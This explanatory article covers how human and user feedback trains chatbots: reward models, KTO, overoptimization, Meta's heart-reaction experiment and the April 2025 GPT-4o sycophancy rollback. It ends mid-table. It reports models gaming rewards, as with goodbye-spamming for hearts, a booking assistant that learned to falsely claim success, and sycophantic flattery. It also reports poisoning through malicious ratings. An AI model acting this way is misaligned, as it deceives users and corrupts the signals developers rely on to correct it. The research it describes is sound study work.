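# Sources of human feedback for training conversational AI, and alternatives to ratings from real users

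## How feedback trains a conversational AI, and who can give it

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that continue a text fragment by fragment using probabilities learned from a very large amount of writing. Learning to continue text does not teach a program to answer a question well or refuse a dangerous request. Developers therefore add a stage of training in which people judge the program's answers and the program changes in response. This stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce answers that score highly on a measure built from people's judgements.

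The judgements can come from users or raters. Users talk to the system for their own purposes, so they know what they wanted but often cannot tell whether an answer is true. Raters, whom companies hire to judge answers under written instructions, have time to check facts but must guess what the user wanted. Developers also use AI models in place of users or raters, and draw conclusions from behaviour that nobody intended as a rating.

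### The training steps

Before the method was used on chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those picks, and the robot or game player learned to behave in ways the network predicted people would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers had no ready-made scoring rule for backflips. They asked for comparisons because people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them.

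Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 in a sequence that became the template:

1. The developers start from a pre-trained model, which can continue text but follows instructions poorly.
2. Raters write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts here.
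3. The model writes several answers to each of a larger set of prompts (about 33,000), and raters rank between four and nine of them at a time. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to predict how people would score a new answer. Some papers call it a preference model. Its output is a single number.
5. In the reinforcement learning step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody reads the answers at this point.

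About 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test supplied the judgements. Raters later preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the raters had not written the prompts and so could misread what a customer wanted, and that the result reflected the preferences of one small group and the researchers who instructed it.

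Developers still follow this outline but use more kinds of data and reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, describes training on example answers from people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on many reward signals at once. A reward signal is any number used in training to score an answer. OpenAI's signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights affect how the model turns out, but OpenAI does not disclose them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, similarly reports that training now often includes synthetic data that models generate from a written specification or constitution, while human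 feedback remains central.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison names a winner and gives no score. To get scores, the reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap can also be calculated from raters' preferences, because it equals the logarithm of the odds. If 70% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85.

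Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 1, which implies a 0.73 probability that the rater chooses A. The error is −ln(0.73), or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and 1.31 if the rater chose B, which leads to a larger correction. Christiano and colleagues also treated one choice in ten as random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better option is.

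Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, because adding ten points to every score changes none of its predictions. A score of 3 on its own is therefore uninformative until someone chooses a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs by shifting the scale until the example answers written by the raters averaged zero.

The formula also gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is judging. This matters when choosing raters, because a 70% preference for A can mean that everyone mildly prefers A, or that seven people in ten strongly prefer A and the other three prefer B just as strongly. The gap in scores is 0.85 in both cases, and the reinforcement learning step then pushes towards A for everyone. Disagreement on this scale is common. Among OpenAI's trained raters, inter-rater agreement (the rate at which two judges of the same answers reach the same verdict)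 was about 73%.

### Learning from single ratings

Products rarely collect comparisons. An explicit rating, which a user gives on purpose, is usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that the standard method does not directly apply to such data. That method needs two answers to the same prompt. A thumbs-up on a recipe and a thumbs-down on a tax question cannot be treated as a comparison, because they come from different people with different problems.

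Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for this case. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who held that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In outline it works like this:

- The developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model. For each rated answer, KTO compares how probable the model in training makes that answer with how probable the frozen copy makes it. The logarithm of that ratio is the answer's implied reward, r.
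- KTO estimates a reference point, z, for how far the model has drifted in general. It does this cheaply, by matching prompts with answers that belong to other prompts in the same batch.
- For an answer with a thumbs-up, training raises S(β(r − z)); for one with a thumbs-down, it raises S(β(z − r)). S is the S-shaped curve from the comparison formula, and β sets how quickly it flattens.

A model gains nothing by making every answer more probable, because r and z rise together. It has to learn what distinguishes the approved answers from the rest.

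Because the curve is flat at both ends, an answer whose r is very far from z barely changes the model, so a mistaken click on it does little damage. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this can also keep KTO from learning from a correct rating on a hard case. To handle lopsided data, KTO gives good and bad examples separate weights. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, they suggest counting each good example 10 to 15 times as heavily as each bad one.

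In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs without a reward model, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. However, most of the data came from existing comparison sets split into single labels. A product's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users who choose to click, a different and probably worse sample. The researchers expect DPO to do better when a developer already has clean, consistent pairs.

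KTO is still in use, and *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on it. OpenAI instead used its thumbs data as an additional reward signal.

### Why a high score can stop meaning a good answer

A reward model learns from a limited number of judgements, so it overrates some answers and underrates others. Reinforcement learning favours answers that score highly, which include the overrated ones as well as the good ones. This is a form of gaming the feedback, which means earning high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the judge instead of giving better answers, and it can happen without any intention on the model's part.

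Suppose, as a simple example, that each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, with quality and error equally spread out. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. The other point is error, because searching for high scores selects for error as well as quality. In this example, searching harder still improves the answers, but by less than the scores suggest. Real systems can do worse. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies went on almost endlessly. To fix this, they kept collecting comparisons as the player changed.

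Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements would have cost too much at the necessary scale, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and treated its verdicts as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons, and the researchers then optimised answers against the small ones. True quality first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores went on rising. When the language model wrote many answers and the reward model picked the best, true quality followed

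R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = a/2b. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. More comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did hardly better than chance.

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the setup of Ouyang and colleagues, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the starting model has its score reduced by 2.3 times the penalty's weight. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier on the same curve and did not raise the peak, though they warned that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment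 Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of decline, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO-type methods, which do not use a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives and tests a limit on how much more data can help. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. The experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises √log M by only about 40%. The formula implies that K should grow in step with log M, since a tighter limit on divergence wastes data and a looser one invites gaming.

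That study also used an AI model in place of people, and its result has not yet been tested with human judgements. Extra comparisons reduce the reward model's mistakes about what its judge prefers, but they don't correct a judge who is wrong in the same direction every time. For example, Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant on ratings from simulated users who could not see that the booking tool had failed. Those users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

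### Who can judge

Before collecting any feedback, a developer needs to know what each kind of judge can see. The table shows this, as well as who is affected by the result and who pays.

| Source | Who judges | What the judge can see | Does the judge bear the consequences? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People using the system for their own purposes | Their own aim and circumstances; often not whether the answer is true, or what the system did out of sight | Yes, but often only after rating | Almost nothing to the developer; attention and privacy to the user |
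| Raters and experts | People working for the developer under written instructions | The conversation and whatever they can check; not the user's intention or what happened next | No | Wages, screening and training; more for specialists |
| Simulated users | An AI model playing the user | The user's side of the conversation and an invented background | No | Computing, plus checks against real users |
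| AI graders | An AI model reading from outside | Whatever the developer supplies, including hidden steps and written rules | No | Computing, plus writing the rules and checking verdicts against people |
| Proxy signals | Nobody; the developer infers a verdict | Behaviour or a later outcome, without the reasons for it | The user does, without having given a verdict | Little to record; more to interpret, and privacy to the user |

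A proxy signal is anything measurable, other than a rating, that is used to indicate quality. Examples are session length, a follow-up message or a later outcome.

The column on consequences makes users look slightly better as raters than they are. Users live with the advice they get, but they rate it within moments, before a bad plan has had time to go wrong. Sharma and colleagues likewise criticize preference data in general because most of it captures what people want in the short term.

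Old figures for the cost of human feedback are misleading. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage of the time. Their contractors needed three to five seconds to judge a pair of video clips. Checking a long answer about drug interactions takes longer, and a rater qualified to do it is paid more.

Simulated users and AI graders are easy to confuse because both are AI models that produce verdicts. A simulated user takes part in the conversation by writing the user's messages, and sometimes the user's ratings, and should know only what that user would know. An AI grader scores the answers without taking part, usually against written rules. In the booking experiment, a small Llama model played the customers and rated the assistant, while GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and recorded whether the assistant had lied.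 In another of the study's scenarios, GPT-4o-mini also supplied the users' ratings, so the same model can fill either role. A developer needs a simulated user that knows only what a customer would know to learn how customers would react, and a grader with access to the tool's error message to find out whether the booking exists.

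## Collecting ratings from users

Someone who asks a chatbot for help writing a letter to contest a rejected insurance claim is the best judge of whether the answer helped, because they know what the insurer refused to pay for and, some weeks later, whether the letter worked.

Programming gives some idea of how valuable users' knowledge is for training. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained Tencent's code-completion tool on the code that programmers ended up with after correcting its suggestions. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The programmers gave no explicit ratings. Their corrections took far more effort than a thumbs-up, and they had a reason to get them right because they needed the code to run. Explicit ratings draw on the same knowledge and take users less time and effort, but their value depends on what users are asked and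 which users respond.

### What each form of rating records

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* and found that eight had no way to give feedback. The others typically offered a thumbs-up and thumbs-down, often followed by preset reasons or a text box. Nearly all prompted users for complaints, but far fewer for praise.

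| Form | What it records | What it leaves out | How developers train on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval or disapproval of a reply, or sometimes of a whole conversation | The reason, and whether another answer would have been better | As single labels, for a reward model or a method such as KTO |
| Emoji reaction | A feeling about a message | Whether the answer was correct or useful | By predicting how likely a reply is to get the reaction |
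| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers to the same prompt the user prefers | Whether either answer is any good | As comparisons, in the standard method |
| Written comment | The reason for a verdict | The views of everyone who will not type | After people or models have sorted the comments or written better answers |

Users do not always agree on what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to. Frik and colleagues, who worked with eBay, asked 13 eBay users to try a prototype. Some thought the thumbs under a generated item were for rating that item, while others thought they were for rating the whole feature. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a tool with separate ratings for each reply, given during the chat, and for the entire conversation, given afterwards. A developer can't tell from a single thumbs-down on a ten-reply conversation where the problem occurred.

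Thumbs ratings also miss some of the worst failures. When the scenario involved serious harm, some of the eBay users skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report the problem. The preset reasons that Frik and colleagues examined always covered quality, such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes bias or harm. A developer who uses thumbs-down clicks to count harmful answers will therefore undercount them. Listing harm among the preset reasons and combining the clicks with reports from other menus can help.

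Side-by-side choices suit the standard training method best. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes two versions in ChatGPT. In 2023 the interface asked people who had regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same. By May 2024 it sometimes showed two answers and asked users which they preferred. People often regenerate an answer because they disliked it, which biases the comparison toward the new one. Showing two answers to randomly chosen users avoids this bias but makes them read twice as much.

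Users can explain their ratings in comments, but fewer people write them. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 29% had written a comment. Most commenters wanted to improve the system's performance, and concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the listed motives. Somebody also has to interpret the comments before they can be used as a reward signal. OpenAI did something similar with answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, it combined these flags with extra labelled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

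### Turning clicks into training data

A rating is useless without the conversation it refers to, so the developer has to store both, if the user has given permission, and then clean and sample them.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta filters users' conversations with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for safety and privacy before using them for rating or training. The privacy checks use both fixed rules and AI models to find high-risk identifiers. Rules easily catch a phone number but are less likely to catch a user who mentions being the only midwife on a small island. Trained staff should therefore also check a sample of the cleaned conversations.

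Meta then drops near-duplicate prompts. At least 10% of the sample must be first turns of a conversation, and no character can supply more than 3% of the conversations. Without this cap, fans of a few popular characters would have a large influence on how all the others talk. Nie and colleagues also match the sample to real traffic, or to a chosen target, on features such as language and the user's purpose.

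Thumbs and emoji pose a further difficulty because they rate single answers rather than compare pairs. KTO is one solution. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler one, training a reward model to predict the rating itself. The researchers randomly kept one answer from each pair in an existing set of comparisons and labelled it as accepted or rejected. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. Real thumbs are a harder case because users have usually seen only one answer, whereas the people behind these labels had seen both.

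### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Han and colleagues went on to train Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, on reactions from its users. Users could long-press a reply and choose a heart emoji called Love. The researchers chose this signal partly because it was the best predictor of who would keep using the chatbot. A user whose share of Love reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it cannot show that the replies users loved made them return.

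Users gave a Love reaction (a heart) to about 0.1% of replies. A model could reach 99.9% accuracy by always predicting no reaction, so Han and colleagues built a training set of one million examples in which 10% had a heart. Collecting those 100,000 hearts at the natural rate would take about 100 million replies, which makes the method impractical for small products. The researchers also labelled every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most users who left no heart had probably expressed no opinion.

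The reward model trained on this data, P[Love], estimates how likely a reply is to receive a Love reaction (a heart). Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among real users. However, the model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

For the live test, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), built from expert raters' judgements, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts for each.

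| Weight on P[Love] | Love reactions per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in offline tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 280 more hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user can send many.

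The model became less helpful as it received more heart reactions from users. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% and 16%, but only differences between reward scores are meaningful, not percentage changes. The 0.25 difference between the first and last versions implies that a rater would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time.

The version with the highest weight also learned to game the feedback by saying goodbye to people who were still talking, sometimes turn after turn when their messages were unclear. Users often gave a heart as they were leaving, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The researchers saw no repeated goodbyes at the lower weight and considered that version a healthy balance, but its use of "bye" had almost tripled,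 so it was already moving in the same direction. They suggest counting P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high, but did not test this.

Optimising for Love reactions (hearts) mostly made the chatbot's tone more cheerful. These reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A developer could not conclude from the increase that the chatbot had become better at answering questions.

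### Using ratings only to rank answers

Nie and colleagues were more cautious with user ratings. In live tests between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of their eight new models increased engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. The main reward came from trained raters, so these gains do not show what user ratings can achieve alone. The researchers also trained models to predict user signals, including the thumbs-up, and found several reasons not to use them directly in reinforcement learning:

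- Users often skip the thumbs on a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead. The prediction therefore favours long answers over questions that might have improved them.
- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, which encourages sycophancy.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation without assessing the reply.
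- The predictions depend too much on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest reply.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the thumbs-up prediction only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies. Meta's models write several replies to a real prompt, and the next model is trained to imitate the best one if its score is high enough. Prediction errors do less damage here than in reinforcement learning because they can only affect which of a few existing replies is chosen.

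### Who rates and who does not

Most replies never receive a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, gave thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% in deployed products, with some topics rated 10 to 30 times as often as others. These figures are second-hand. Surveys can suggest much higher rates. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's ChatGPT survey, more than half of those who used the thumbs said they gave ratings at least half the times they used ChatGPT, but the survey deliberately recruited people who give feedback and relied on their memory.

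When users rate replies on some topics more often than others, the data is skewed even if every rating is honest. Suppose a product produces 100,000 replies a week. Users rate 1% of the 95,000 ordinary replies, which gives 950 ratings, and 5% of the 5,000 replies in emotionally intense conversations, which gives 250. The intense conversations are 5% of the traffic but supply 21% of the 1,200 ratings. A model trained on these ratings without correction would learn disproportionately from people who are distressed, in love or angry.

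The developer can correct this imbalance by weighting. Each ordinary rating represents 100 replies and each intense one represents 20, so the ordinary ratings should count five times as heavily. If 70% of ordinary ratings and 90% of intense ones are positive, the raw approval rate is 74% and the corrected rate is 71%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* gives the general formula:

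Q = Σ πc qc

Here πc is topic c's share of the traffic, qc is the estimated approval rate within that topic, and the sum runs over all topics. A poor estimate for even one topic can make the result unreliable. If a topic with 10% of the traffic has just four ratings, changing one of them moves the overall figure by 2.5 percentage points.

Weighting by topic does not help when users' opinions affect whether they rate. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) argues that satisfied and dissatisfied people click feedback buttons more often than neutral ones. If 80 users in 100 are satisfied, and the 20 dissatisfied ones are three times as likely to click, only 57% of ratings will be positive, and the developer cannot recover the 80% from the ratings alone. Developers can check for this bias by asking a random sample of users for a rating, although some will ignore the request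 or find it annoying.

Raters may also differ from other users in experience. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written comments, but both associations were weak. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. This age and gender mix may reflect where the researchers recruited, so it is poor evidence about who rates in general.

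Some people do not rate replies because they never find the button. Among the 78 survey respondents who had not used ChatGPT's feedback features, about a third said they did not know about them, which was the most common reason. Frik and colleagues found that buttons are harder to discover when users must hover over or long-press a reply, as Meta's users had to do to leave a heart. All of their participants noticed thumbs placed directly below the answer. Moving a button may change who rates as well as how many people do, so a shift in ratings after a redesign does not necessarily mean the model has changed.

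### Joking, hostile and malicious ratings

Some people rate answers as a joke or to cause damage. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) simulates the effect on a classifier that learns from users' labels to separate safe messages from unsafe ones. Its error rate was 4% when all users were honest and 31% when half were trolls who reversed the labels. Trolls who mislabelled only the unsafe messages raised it to 21%.

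Removing all the trolls' data brought the error down to 8%. The remaining damage came from having less data. This is the best result a filter could achieve, because the simulation assumes that the developer knows who the trolls are. In a real product, the developer can limit how many ratings each account contributes and set aside accounts that repeatedly give wrong ratings in clear cases, such as praising an obviously dangerous answer. Applying the same rule to matters of taste would exclude honest people with unusual preferences.

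Han and colleagues tried filtering out ratings that worked against safety, but this only slightly reduced the bias against refusals. They kept the adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. Safety violations still rose slightly in both versions trained on Love reactions.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could also plant false claims in small test models by giving malicious ratings. After each round of training on user ratings, developers should therefore compare the new model's factual answers with the old one's, and keep the old model so they can restore it if needed.

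## Why user ratings reward agreement

Even without jokes and malicious clicks, user ratings are biased because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. A model trained on these ratings can become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

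### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI typically built an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

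Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination, not the thumbs data alone, had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

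An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points overall. At 40%, it wins by 0.2. The two answers tie at one third, so a developer who tests one modest increase at a time may see nothing wrong until the total weight passes that point.

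The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

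Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the choice in more detail in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they used it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

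The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. The reporters also write that teams inside the company reached a simpler diagnosis, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since adding weight to one signal reduces the influence of the others.

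OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. According to a comparison of the prompts by someone posting as Pliny, reported in Fortune (2025), OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. The old instruction may have contributed to the problem, but rewording a prompt does not undo what a model has learned in training.

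The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, although chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some versions with volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

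### How a slight preference grows in training

Researchers had described the bias well before this update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper led by Mrinank Sharma, analysed judgements that raters had made for Anthropic. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and optimising against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. A developer therefore cannot assume that replacing users with raters will solve the problem.

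The bias in the judgements need not be large. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 55% of the time. The comparison formula turns this into a score gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Reinforcement learning then makes the agreeing answer more probable until the penalty for drifting from the starting model cancels its advantage. At that point its odds against the other answer have grown by a factor of

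exp(gap / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would now agree with the user 88% of the time. This is the end point of ideal training, and a developer who stops early will see a smaller shift.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. This is plausible for more data of the same kind, which would contain the same bias, but developers can still limit sycophancy, as OpenAI's primary reward signal did before the April update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training step instead so that it cannot increase agreement with the user's stance, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would have produced. This does not remove agreement already present in the starting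 model, and developers would also have to check that it does not discourage agreement with users who are right.

### Which conversations Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same bias in a working product. They sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and had a Claude model classify each one. The classifier looked for three kinds of risk:

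- **Distorted beliefs.** For example, the assistant confirms a user's suspicion that colleagues are secretly coordinating against them.
- **Distorted value judgements.** A user asks whether a partner is a bad person, and the assistant delivers a verdict without asking what matters to the user in a relationship.
- **Distorted actions.** The assistant writes every message in a family dispute and the user sends them unchanged.

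The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or does next. Over 95% of the classifier's severity labels were within one step of the human label on a four-step scale. This tolerance is generous, since one step can separate a mild case from a moderate one.

For all three kinds of risk, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated interactions. The patterns were consistent across subject areas, so generous ratings in one area, such as relationships, do not fully explain the difference.

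They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and here the ratings diverged:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
|---|---|
| A risk of distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had made a value judgement that was not truly their own | Substantially lower |
| The user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant drafted | Substantially lower |

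The lower ratings are less reassuring than they look, because the classifier often identified these cases from the user's expressed regret, for instance a complaint that a message the assistant had written did not sound like them. Users who regret an answer tend to rate it badly. Someone who sent a similar message and never came back to complain would not appear in these rows. People who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, so they had no reason to give a thumbs-down.

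Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may have been meant for the harmless replies. The researchers also did not know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The study shows that users often approve of risky conversations, but not that they approve because of the risky part.

Interactions with moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated data during the year, though they stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. As models improved, users may have had fewer basic failures to complain about, so emotionally difficult conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. A developer who trains on each month's ratings may therefore be learning from a different mix of people and problems each time.

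Researchers outside Anthropic have few ways to check these findings. Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders must rely on analyses that AI companies choose to publish or on public datasets that over-represent casual use. It has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions ran their own studies on Claude data.

### Whether a reward model corrects the bias

Developers seldom train on raw thumbs alone, so it matters whether a reward model built from broader judgements filters out the risky answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this with conversations that an AI model wrote for the purpose:

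1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a risky answer, such as a claim to confirm or a request to be told what to do.
2. A smaller Claude model, under instructions to behave badly, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most reliably produced risky answers.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of these, without such instructions, and an AI grader marked which ones were risky.
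4. A reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness picked the best answer from groups of increasing size, up to all 32.

The reward model has more influence over the result when it picks from a larger group of answers. For comparison, the researchers calculated how often a picker choosing from four answers would select a risky one if half of all answers were risky. A picker that avoided risky answers whenever possible would still select one about 6% of the time, while a picker that chose them whenever possible would select one about 94% of the time.

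With the real reward model, the share of risky answers stayed close to its starting level however many answers there were to choose from. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, because the reward model did not strongly favor risky answers. But it did not reliably reject them either, although its training was meant to make it favor honest, harmless answers. The average could also have stayed the same because the reward model favored risky answers in some conversations and rejected them in others.

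The researchers chose the test conversations to provoke bad answers, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The grader also sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained against this grader might get a model that gives the same orders and adds a polite disclaimer.

### Experiments with flattering advice

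Ratings from a live product cannot show whether users approve of an answer because it flatters them. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign people to flattering or critical answers, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how often AI models endorsed users' actions. Eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

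Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States followed. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read an answer that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. One of these experiments also varied whether the answer sounded warm or neutral, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

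In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Half of them talked to a model that took their side. It endorsed them as often as leading commercial systems do, so the flattery was no stronger than people might meet in ordinary use. Participants then rated themselves and the model on seven-point scales.

| Effect of flattering answers compared with critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
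|---|---|---|
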